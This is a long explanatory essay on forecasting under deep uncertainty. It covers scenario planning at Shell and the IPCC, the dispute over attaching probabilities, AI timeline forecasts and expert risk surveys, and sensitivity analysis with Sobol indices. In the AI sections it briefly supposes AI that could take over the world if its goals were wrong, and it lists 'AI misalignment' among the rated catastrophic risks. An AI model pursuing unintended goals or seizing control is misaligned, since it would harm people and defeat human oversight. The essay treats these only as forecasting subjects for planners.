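The amount of algae is the indicator to watch, because measuring it after two years will show the council which column applies. If measuring is cheap, doing nothing is never better than checking and is much worse in the boom, so the council can rule that out without discussing probabilities. Checking is also cheaper on average than building now, unless the chance of the boom is above two-thirds. A councillor who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 50% can therefore agree to wait and check.

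The assumptions in a column have to change together because they depend on one another. If the planners varied only the doubling time, they would test the plant against fast-growing algae and today's tax revenue, even though the farms that feed the algae also pay taxes. In the decline scenario, the town has more time but less money, and it might not be able to afford the plant.

The assumptions leave out the council's own decision, because a scenario in which the council has already built the plant can't help it decide whether to build. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, states the general rule that planners can treat other people's decisions as uncertain, like the weather, but should separate out the choices of the people they advise.

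Three scenarios set out in columns are easy to compare, but the number of scenarios grows quickly as forecasters include more uncertainties. In a second article also called *Scenarios* (1985), Wack recalled telling a well-known futurist that his six scenarios were beautifully written but "impenetrable" for managers.

### The IPCC's forty emissions scenarios

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios that run to 2100 and follow four storylines. In A1, the world grows rich quickly, poor countries catch up, and population peaks mid-century. A2 is a divided world in which population keeps rising and technology spreads slowly. B1 has the same population as A1, but its economy shifts towards services and clean technology. In B2, people look for local solutions and growth is moderate.

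The modelling teams turned the storylines into numbers. For some of the runs they agreed to keep population, economic output and energy use within set bounds, and they chose their other inputs freely. Comparing such runs shows how far emissions can differ between models even when the teams start from the same story. The IPCC used six of the 40 as illustrations. Three of these are versions of A1, which rely mainly on fossil fuels (A1FI), on a balance of sources (A1B) or mainly on other energy (A1T). The values for 2100 are these:

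| | A1FI | A1B | A1T | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| World output (trillions of 1990 dollars) | 525 | 529 | 550 | 243 | 328 | 235 |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels (billions of tonnes of carbon a year) | 30.3 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 28.9 | 5.2 | 13.8 |

A1FI and A2 have nearly the same emissions, but A1FI has 7 billion rich people and A2 has 15 billion much poorer ones, so a government would need different policies in each to reduce emissions. The three versions of A1 hardly differ in population or output, but their emissions differ sevenfold because of the energy they use.

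Combining figures from different columns would produce a world that fits none of the storylines. With A2's population and A1FI's income and emissions per person, world output would exceed $1,100 trillion and emissions would reach 64 billion tonnes, both at least twice the highest figure in the table. This world would have A1's wealth but not its small families, which are partly a result of that wealth.

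The scenarios contain no new climate policies, so that governments could use them to judge the effects of such policies. The IPCC refused to name a central or most likely scenario, and it chose four storylines partly because an even number of storylines has no middle one. Seventeen of the 40 scenarios belong to the A1 storyline and only six to A2, but these shares, like the Greenland counts, are not probabilities.

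### Whether anyone could give the odds

Schneider wanted the IPCC to estimate how likely its scenarios were. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a natural event from repeated observations, but the coming century will happen only once and its emissions depend on choices people have not yet made.

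A general rule against putting probabilities on human choices would prohibit too much. Insurers put odds on theft, which is a human choice, and a probability can express how confident someone is without any record of repeated trials. The argument against probabilities is much stronger when the people asking for them are also making the choice. A port manager deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence on world emissions, so a probability for those emissions would be useful. For negotiators deciding whether to cut emissions, the same probability would include a guess about their own decision.

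*Global-Change Scenarios* gives an example of the contradiction that can follow. Suppose analysts leave out high-emissions futures because they expect governments to adopt strict policies. If governments look at the remaining futures and conclude that strict policies are unnecessary, they have removed the reason for leaving the others out. Analysts advising the port manager can reasonably drop an extreme future that they expect governments to prevent, but those advising the negotiators can't.

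Lempert and colleagues have a different objection. It concerns deep uncertainty, which they define as a situation where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or how to value the outcomes. Asking experts for probabilities can then do harm, because experts routinely underestimate uncertainty and a government may prepare only for the futures they consider likely. Politicians also tend to believe the experts whose odds suit their existing priorities. And once a number is published, people tend to treat it as a fact, even if it only summarises opinions.

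Politicians can be just as selective with scenarios, however, by picking the one that suits them. Without probabilities, it is harder to object that the chosen scenario is unlikely. Lempert and colleagues don't claim that their alternative, robust decision making, is free of such judgements. Analysts start with the available policies and look for futures in which each would fail, so they still have to choose which policies and futures to consider.

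They also accept that probabilities are likely to be more useful when scientists can define the limits of a problem or when there are few ways to hedge. In the lake example, the council could hedge by waiting, because it was able to build late. If it had to build now or never, it would need a probability for the boom, as the minister does in the doubling example.

### Scenarios for AI in 2030

In 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND applied the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. They found that forecasts depend heavily on definitions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that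 outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even people with similar training and the same data often disagree.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and they could prepare for AGI in the same way. The researchers also recommend that agencies decide in advance which developments would make them revise their plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or AI that automates more than half of AI research. They would also like forecasters to answer conditional questions, because officials who know that an event has a 20% chance still don't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

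The comparison with Taiwan is sensible, but it includes a judgement about likelihood. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan rather than many other conceivable wars because they think it plausible enough to deserve the effort. Sarma and colleagues make a similar judgement. They largely assume that investment and progress in AI will continue, and don't develop the scenario in which AI stagnates.

An OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), does cover stagnation. It describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take a person hours. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to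 the scenarios and judge the evidence too weak to rule any of them out.

The British government has a more detailed set of scenarios. The first version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), began with five critical uncertainties, whose extremes combine in 32 ways. Analysts removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new version, the same office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5. A high score for distribution means that many companies compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means that AI is safe.

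| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Such a table can show differences in outcome that a forecast of capability would miss. AI is equally capable in the third and fourth columns, but unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth and reaches the level of a recession in Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and firms mostly use AI to produce more, whereas in Transformation Economy most firms use it to replace staff. An employment ministry that tracked only the technology's progress would not know which scenario to prepare for.

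The table is less informative about extreme progress. The top score for capability appears only once, together with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Officials therefore can't use the table to examine a rapid take-off that developers keep under control, or to separate the effects of fast progress from those of poor security.

The Government Office for Science excluded estimates of likelihood, but its choice of scenarios still involves them, because leaving out a future amounts to judging that it isn't likely enough to plan for. Even its lowest capability score describes AI that is substantially better than the systems of June 2026. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, thought AI could plausibly plateau at roughly its level at the time, but the British set has no such scenario. That omission may well be right, given how fast AI has advanced.

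Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that when scenarios have no explicit weights, the mix of scenarios determines how much each kind of event counts. US emergency planners used 15 national scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed, and the list was skewed because 12 of the 15 were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing the dimensions in advance and writing a scenario for every combination, so that three yes-or-no questions give eight scenarios. This makes the bias easier to see, but someone still has to choose the questions. Most of the paper's own scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

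### Whether scenarios led to better decisions

Much of scenario planning's reputation comes from its use at Shell. strategy+business credits it with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 energy crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. The Harvard Business Review article more cautiously credits Wack and his colleagues with having envisioned the turmoil "to some extent", and maintains that the practice was never really about predicting the future.

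These defences are hard to combine. If Shell's planners were not trying to predict anything, their successful predictions are weak evidence for the method. If the successes count, all the scenarios that never happened must be counted too. A few successes are also easy to get. A team that writes scenarios about four unrelated shocks, each with a 20% chance, has a 59% chance of at least one happening.

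A better test is whether Shell made different decisions and gained from them. Wack knew that this was the hard part, and compared scenarios that don't change how managers see the world to water on a stone. But his account is that of the man who ran the exercise, and nobody can know what Shell would have done in 1973 without scenarios. The scenarios may also have had a purpose besides planning. Oil-producing countries and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth, were describing oil as scarce, and scenarios full of innovation gave Shell a way to answer them. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* reports that other organisations' success with the method has varied widely, so Shell, the most famous case, may be a poor guide to the usual result.

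Some researchers whom Hughes cites in a review of scenario methods think that what people learn from writing scenarios matters more than whether the scenarios are reliable. That is plausible, since writing *AI 2027* taught its authors how hard it was to find a realistic happy ending. But people can learn a lot from writing scenarios and still make the same decision as before.

Evidence from governments is mostly about whether scenarios are used. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first AI scenarios widely to test policies, but this doesn't show that the policies improved. *Global-Change Scenarios* had to speculate about how scenarios could inform particular climate decisions, because there was "rather thin current practice" to draw on. Practice was most advanced among people who adapt to climate change, such as managers of water supplies and coasts.

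Mengesha and colleagues think AI scenarios remain underused because nobody turns them into a list of what a government must be able to do. In a pilot, they rated such capabilities against their scenarios under several decision rules, including one that counted only the worst cases. Putting institutions on a crisis footing and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds, a government could start on both before agreeing how likely any scenario is. But the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and puts little weight on the ranking.

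Britain's pandemic preparations show more clearly what a second scenario could have added. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as Covid-19 did. Planners working through a scenario with such a disease would have seen the gap, for instance in plans that relied on isolating people once they felt ill. The scenario would have taken little work to write, although the need for it is easier to see now than it was in 2008.

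## Probabilities for dates and outcomes

A second pandemic scenario would have shown Britain's planners a gap in their preparations. To decide how much money to divert from influenza to fill it, they would also have needed some idea of how likely each kind of disease was. Governments have to divide one budget among many dangers, and people who want forecasts to include probabilities think a list of possible futures gives too little help with this.

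### Schneider's case for odds

Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, used the classical definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Scientists therefore have to work out what can happen and how likely it is. Politicians then judge what is dangerous or fair. An honest politician has to rank global warming against housing, security, health research and clean water, which requires knowing the probabilities as well as the consequences.

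Schneider's example was an asteroid ten kilometres across. A collision would be an unimaginable catastrophe, but preventing one is nobody's main concern because the odds are about one in 100 million a year. He put the odds of "nasty" climate events at one in two or higher.

He argued that if scientists refuse to give odds, politicians will guess what the experts think. In the IPCC's 2007 summary of this argument, experts, unlike politicians guessing on their own, have established techniques for controlling the known biases in such judgements.

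Schneider also showed that a median can hide the chance of a much worse outcome. One published estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had a median of about 2°C but gave a 10% chance of 6.8°C or more, roughly the temperature difference between an ice age and a warm period.

He accepted that probabilities for the coming century are subjective. Scientists can test a climate model against the cooling that follows a volcanic eruption, but they can't test a whole model of the year 2100 until that year arrives. He thought scientists should publish the odds anyway and say that they had little confidence in them.

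The dispute peaked at an IPCC meeting in Marrakech, where almost everyone who had written the emissions scenarios defended a description of the six illustrative ones as "equally sound". Schneider found it ridiculous to consider B1, a rich and egalitarian world with clean technology, as likely as A1FI, a rich world that runs on fossil fuels. He regularly asked his lecture audiences which was more likely, and of the thousands of people who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen chose B1.

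A show of hands ranks risks but doesn't give their probabilities, and people who attend a climatologist's lectures are not a panel of independent experts. It is also easier to estimate a probability for an asteroid impact than for a climate outcome, because several impacts in 600 million years give a rate, whereas the coming century will happen only once. Schneider's point about ranking still holds despite these objections. A government that spends more on the climate than on asteroids has already judged the odds, and other people can dispute that judgement more easily once someone has written it down.

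### Thirty-five scenarios with equal weights

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100 without climate policies, but it didn't say how likely any part of that range was. Wigley and Raper turned the range into a probability distribution in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001). Their paper appeared eleven weeks after Schneider had called for probabilities in *Nature*, and two weeks after Grubler and Nakicenovic had replied to him there.

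Wigley and Raper treated five factors as uncertain. The first was emissions, for which they used 35 of the IPCC's scenarios and gave each the same weight, since the IPCC had declined to call any of them more likely than the rest. The second was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's usual range for it was 1.5 to 4.5°C, also without a probability. They assumed a 90% chance that the true value lay in this range, and a median of 2.6°C. The other three were the carbon cycle (which determines how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air), the cooling effect of airborne particles, and the speed at which heat mixes into the deep ocean.

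They cut the distribution for climate sensitivity into 25 equally probable slices, and those for the last three factors into five slices each. Then they ran a simple climate model on every combination:

35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 runs

Every run counts as equally probable, so the probability of staying below a given temperature is the share of runs that end below it. The median warming was 3.1°C, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Warming beyond either end of the IPCC's range was improbable, with a 1.7% chance of less than 1.4°C and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C. Reaching the top of the range would require both high emissions and a very sensitive climate.

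Some of the assumptions hardly affected the results. When Wigley and Raper replaced their lognormal distribution for climate sensitivity with a flat one, the median moved by less than 0.2°C. Including uncertainty about the carbon cycle raised the 95th percentile only from 4.7 to 4.8°C.

The equal weights are harder to defend. Declining to rank the scenarios is different from saying they are equally likely. Anyone who agreed with Schneider about B1 and A1FI would have to reject the weights. The weights also give A1 nearly three times as much influence as A2, only because the modelling teams wrote more scenarios for it.

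The choice of weights can greatly change the probability of an extreme outcome. Suppose the whole 0.6% chance of exceeding 5.8°C came from the three highest scenarios, which together have about 9% of the weight. Someone who gave those three a third of the weight would get 2.3%, nearly four times as much.

Wigley and Raper wrote that the assumption needed further investigation, and suspected that the high scenarios were too high. Some of these imply severe ozone pollution, which governments would probably try to reduce, and rapid warming might slow the economic growth that drives the emissions. But the calculation leaves out errors in the structure of the climate model and sudden climate "surprises", both of which could widen the interval. The forecast is also conditional on there being no climate policies.

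### Ord's broad curve for AI

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument about AI in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. He thinks most people should spread their probability for when AI will transform the world over a long period, instead of arguing about whether it will happen soon or late, as they usually do. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume their equally well-informed opponents are almost certainly wrong. Many of those opponents have wide distributions.

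Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's distribution at the time for when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard the median given as "four years" would take it to mean between three and five. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

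Ord then divided the same distribution by US presidential term:

| Term | Chance that the AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. The best plan also depends on the term. If the AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be much the same as in 2026. By 2035, Ord suggests, American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own, a financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies, and unemployment may have made voters demand regulation that no government would consider now.

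Ord's own curve is for the arrival of AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. If each half is lognormal, the log-spread is about 1.1 before the median and 1.7 after it, compared with 0.5 in the doubling example. The minister in that example should pay for protection once the chance of arrival within five years exceeds 10%. If told only "2038", the minister would wait, but the chance is about 20% on Ord's curve, so the minister should pay.

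He uses the curve to decide whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have any real effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same calculation, a five-year project begun in March 2026 keeps a little under half its value on Kokotajlo's curve, and it could still be a better choice than a quick project that achieves much less. A planner who had heard only "2030" would have dismissed any five-year project as too late.

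Ord concludes that governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have the opposite problem and neglect work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department.

A broad curve can still change substantially in a few months. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues gave a probability of at least 35% to arrival before 2028 if nobody slows development. A planner who had adopted Kokotajlo's March curve would then have had to revise the plan by the end of the year.

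### How far the forecasters differ

Ord's argument depends on how much informed people disagree, and he collected several of their forecasts:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (early 2025) | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | Most likely 2026–27, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
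| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

These events differ, so part of the spread comes from the definitions. Ord also compares three forecasts from 2023 for the same event, AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra had very different medians, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach.

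Large groups are no more certain than individuals. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined 80% interval ran from years to centuries, and the predicted wait fell by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, whereas it would have fallen only to about 45 if the forecasters had kept to their original date.

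The disagreement among forecasters supports Ord's claim that nobody should be confident of a narrow range. Averaging their forecasts won't necessarily give the true probabilities, because forecasters who read one another and react to the same news can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Whether a broad curve gives officials an excuse

Ord expects many government ministers to respond to such uncertainty by believing whichever date they like, as long as some expert finds it credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts think that outcome is credible too. Ord thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until the event is so close that only crude measures remain.

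He gives no evidence about how ministers behave, and they can misuse a set of scenarios in the same way. With a curve, though, other people can see what a minister is ignoring. If a minister uses Kokotajlo's March curve to plan for 2040, an opponent can ask why the plan ignores the 28% chance of arrival before January 2029.

That works only if the public hears the figure. Ord imagines a smart policymaker summing up Kokotajlo's distribution as "you have no idea when it will happen", since it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and he calls this a pretty good summary. It is better than "four years", but it leaves out the probability needed to keep the minister from choosing a convenient date. "More than one chance in four before the next president takes office" is just as short and much harder to use as an excuse.

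### Probabilities that depend on a policy

Governments also influence the outcome, which is the main reason some researchers refuse to put odds on it. In *Probabilistic scenario analysis* (2014), Van Vuuren and Riahi think researchers can give probabilities for the physical climate, because it follows laws that will continue to hold. But they doubt that anyone can say how likely governments are to adopt a stringent climate policy. As a compromise, they propose treating the policy, or the whole storyline, as a condition and calculating probabilities for everything else.

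In the doubling example, suppose a policy would stretch the doubling time from one year to two. The chance that the danger arrives by year 10 is 50% without the policy and 8% with it. A forecaster who gave the policy a 50% chance of being adopted would publish 29%. A minister deciding whether to adopt it needs the two separate figures, because the policy would reduce the chance by the difference between them, 42 percentage points. The port manager from the emissions dispute needs the 29% figure because he or she has no influence over the policy.

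Van Vuuren and Riahi describe how a 2008 study did this for the IPCC's storylines. The researchers identified the inputs that affected the results most and gave each a central value and a range that suited the storyline. They then drew 500 random combinations and ran a model of the world's energy system on each. Within a storyline, 90% of the results lay in a band of about 40% around the central value. The bands for A1, A2 and B2 overlapped strongly, so emissions would still be quite uncertain even if we knew which of those storylines would occur.

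A later study by Rogelj and colleagues estimated the chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Political delay affected that chance more than uncertainties about the climate's response, energy demand or available technology did. The study didn't test population or economic growth. Because a government can avoid delay, it has good reason to make the probabilities conditional on policy. But this leaves the port manager without a probability for the most important uncertainty.

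### Twenty-four AI risks, with and without mitigation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used two such conditions in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risks for financial firms.

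The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

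They did this twice. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the risks were these:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
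| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers racing one another) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Mitigations also changed the ranking. Environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigations its probability was 12%, the same as for weapons and dangerous capabilities. An agency's priorities would therefore depend on whether it expects others to take sensible precautions.

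Other researchers can also check whether a conclusion depends on the condition. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the ratings with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge. It relied mainly on the business-as-usual figures, because the companies acknowledged so little that new mitigations seemed unlikely. Using the ratings from either condition, it found that the companies were no more likely to acknowledge the severe risks than the mild ones.

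The difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would sway the answers. They concede that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work. The ratings that started highest also had the most room to drop.

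The threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than the word suggests. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. If yearly losses are added together, such a risk would reach half the new threshold within five years without getting worse.

The experts may have been unusually worried. Some nominated themselves, and only a fifth of the 826 invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The study's 95% interval around the 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but this only shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was.

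IDM, an Australian trade publication, opened its report by saying the panel had found "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years. The experts had estimated each risk separately, and nobody asked them how likely at least one catastrophe was. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that probability would be 85%. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%. Both IDM and the study's conclusion also reported the 18 risks without mentioning that the figures assumed no new mitigation.

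### What could show that a probability was right

Hundreds of rain forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning right about how often things happen. A single event can't, but it can favour one forecaster over another. Suppose that the March curves of Ord and Kokotajlo were about the same AI system. If the system arrived by March 2031, that would favour Kokotajlo's curve by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it didn't, that would favour Ord's by at least 1.6. Either result would be much weaker evidence than the quiet window at Parkfield, which had a factor of 14, because broad curves like these give some probability to almost every date.

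The MIT panel gave 24 probabilities, so there is more to check. Under business as usual, the expected number of catastrophes by late 2030 is at least two. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most about 11%, so five years without one would be evidence against the panel's estimates. But the risks are probably not independent, and governments may well introduce new measures before 2030. People would also have to agree on whether damage to democracy had reached the scale of a civilisation.

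The remaining evidence is forecasters' records on other questions. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they admit that this may have made the probabilities less accurate. In long-range forecasting research, specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest is about one-sixtieth of the MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, but one of the tournaments required 800 million deaths where the panel required one million, so it is unclear how much of the gap is real disagreement. Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions also may not do as well on unprecedented ones.

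Engineers who lack past disasters to count can estimate how often each part of a system fails and combine the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why this is difficult for AI. The method assumes that engineers can list the possible failures in advance, but general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The European Union's code of practice still asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate such risks with "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are. One method Jackson and colleagues review gives risk levels in bands and records the assumptions behind them. This method would suit the MIT results, since a band of 10% to 30% for dangerous capabilities would be about as informative to a government as 21.5%, without the false precision.

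## Sensitivity analysis: showing which assumptions drive the result

A government that wants to narrow a forecast of 10% to 30% has to find out which assumptions make the range so wide. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which divides that uncertainty among the inputs responsible for it. Wigley and Raper's 109,375 climate runs were mostly an uncertainty analysis. A full sensitivity analysis would have shown how much of the spread came from each of their five factors, so that researchers could see which factor to study next and which they could safely fix at a rough value.

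### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to its central value, then move each one in turn to its lowest and highest plausible values before putting it back. In the doubling example, where the danger arrives after N doublings of D years each, this gives only the dates in the table's middle row and middle column.

Analysts often draw these results as a tornado chart, named for the funnel shape it takes when there are many inputs. A vertical line marks the central date, year 10, and each input has a horizontal bar that runs from the earliest date it produces to the latest. The longest bar goes on top, so the doubling time's bar, from year 5 to year 20, lies above the threshold's, from year 6 to year 14. Readers can see that the doubling time matters more, and that it could delay the danger by ten years but bring it forward by only five.

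The method takes little computation, since ten inputs need only 21 runs of the model. It is also easy to interpret, because any difference in the result must come from the one input that changed. Changing a single input is the right test for someone considering a policy that would only slow the doubling.

But neither bar reaches year 3 or year 28, the earliest and latest dates in the full table, because those dates require both inputs to be extreme. Saltelli and colleagues found papers that treated the lowest and highest results from changing one input at a time as the whole range of uncertainty. Someone who did that here would conclude that the danger can't come before year 5.

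Changing one input at a time can miss a catastrophe. Suppose a defence takes one, two or four years to build, with two as the central value, and disaster follows if the danger arrives before the defence is ready. Changing only the doubling time brings the danger forward from year 10 to year 5, and changing only the threshold brings it forward to year 6. Changing only the building time delays the defence to year 4, still well before the danger arrives. All three inputs therefore look harmless. But if all three change together, six doublings of half a year each bring the danger in year 3, a year before the defence is ready. Saltelli gives a similar example in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), of a chemical reaction that explodes only for a particular combination of inputs.

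### The sphere in the cube

These blind spots grow quickly as a model gains inputs. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, demonstrated this with geometry. Let each input be one dimension of a cube with sides one unit long, so that every point in the cube is one combination of inputs. The centre of the cube represents the central values. Moving one input to its lowest or highest value leads to the middle of a face, half a unit from the centre. All the tested points therefore lie within a sphere that just touches the faces, and none lies near a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. With k inputs, the sphere fills this share of the cube:

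V(k) = π^(k/2) / ( 2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1) )

Here Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three, 16% for five and about 0.25% for ten. Even 0.25% overstates how much of the space is tested, because the tested points lie only on the ten lines that cross at the centre of the sphere.

The share of the cube that the tests leave out doesn't measure how wrong their result is. In a linear model, changing one input has the same effect whatever the others are, so changing inputs one at a time shows how the model behaves even in the corners. When a model multiplies its inputs, the effect of changing one depends on the others, so single changes can't fully show how the model behaves. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong* warns that many small uncertainties become a huge one when multiplied together.

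Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs, and each is equally likely to be 20% above or 20% below its central value. Changing one input at a time moves the result by only 20%. When all ten vary independently, the result can range from about a ninth of its central value to about six times it. Those extremes are very rare, but the result differs from its central value by at least a factor of two nearly a quarter of the time.

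### Dividing up the variance

A better method varies all the inputs together and then works out how much of the spread each one causes. It measures spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. According to Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, Ilya Sobol laid down the full method in 1993, although Karl Pearson had worked on the idea as early as 1905. The first-order Sobol index of an input X is

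S = Var( E[T | X] ) / Var(T)

where T is the result, here the arrival date, and E[T | X] is the average of T when X has a given value. The top of the fraction measures how far that average moves as X changes.

The calculation needs probabilities, so suppose that the nine dates in the doubling table are equally likely. Their mean is 11.7 years and their variance is 57.6. To find the index of the doubling time, average each row of the table. The averages are 5, 10 and 20 years, and the variance of those three numbers is 38.9, or 68% of 57.6. The same steps with the columns give the index of the threshold:

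| Source | Average dates (years) | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, D | 5, 10, 20 | 38.9 | 68% |
| Threshold, N | 7, 11.7, 16.3 | 14.5 | 25% |
| Interaction | | 4.1 | 7% |
| Total | | 57.6 | 100% |

The remaining 7% comes from the interaction between the two inputs, meaning that the effect of each depends on the value of the other. Four extra doublings delay the danger by two years if each takes half a year, but by eight years if each takes two years. Adding the interaction to an input's own share gives its total Sobol index, which is 75% for the doubling time and 32% for the threshold. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

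A first-order index of 68% means that learning the true doubling time would remove 68% of the variance on average, but the actual reduction depends on what the doubling time turns out to be. If it were half a year, only the dates 3, 5 and 7 would remain possible, and the variance would fall by 95%. If it were two years, the dates 12, 20 and 28 would remain possible, and the variance would fall by only 26%.

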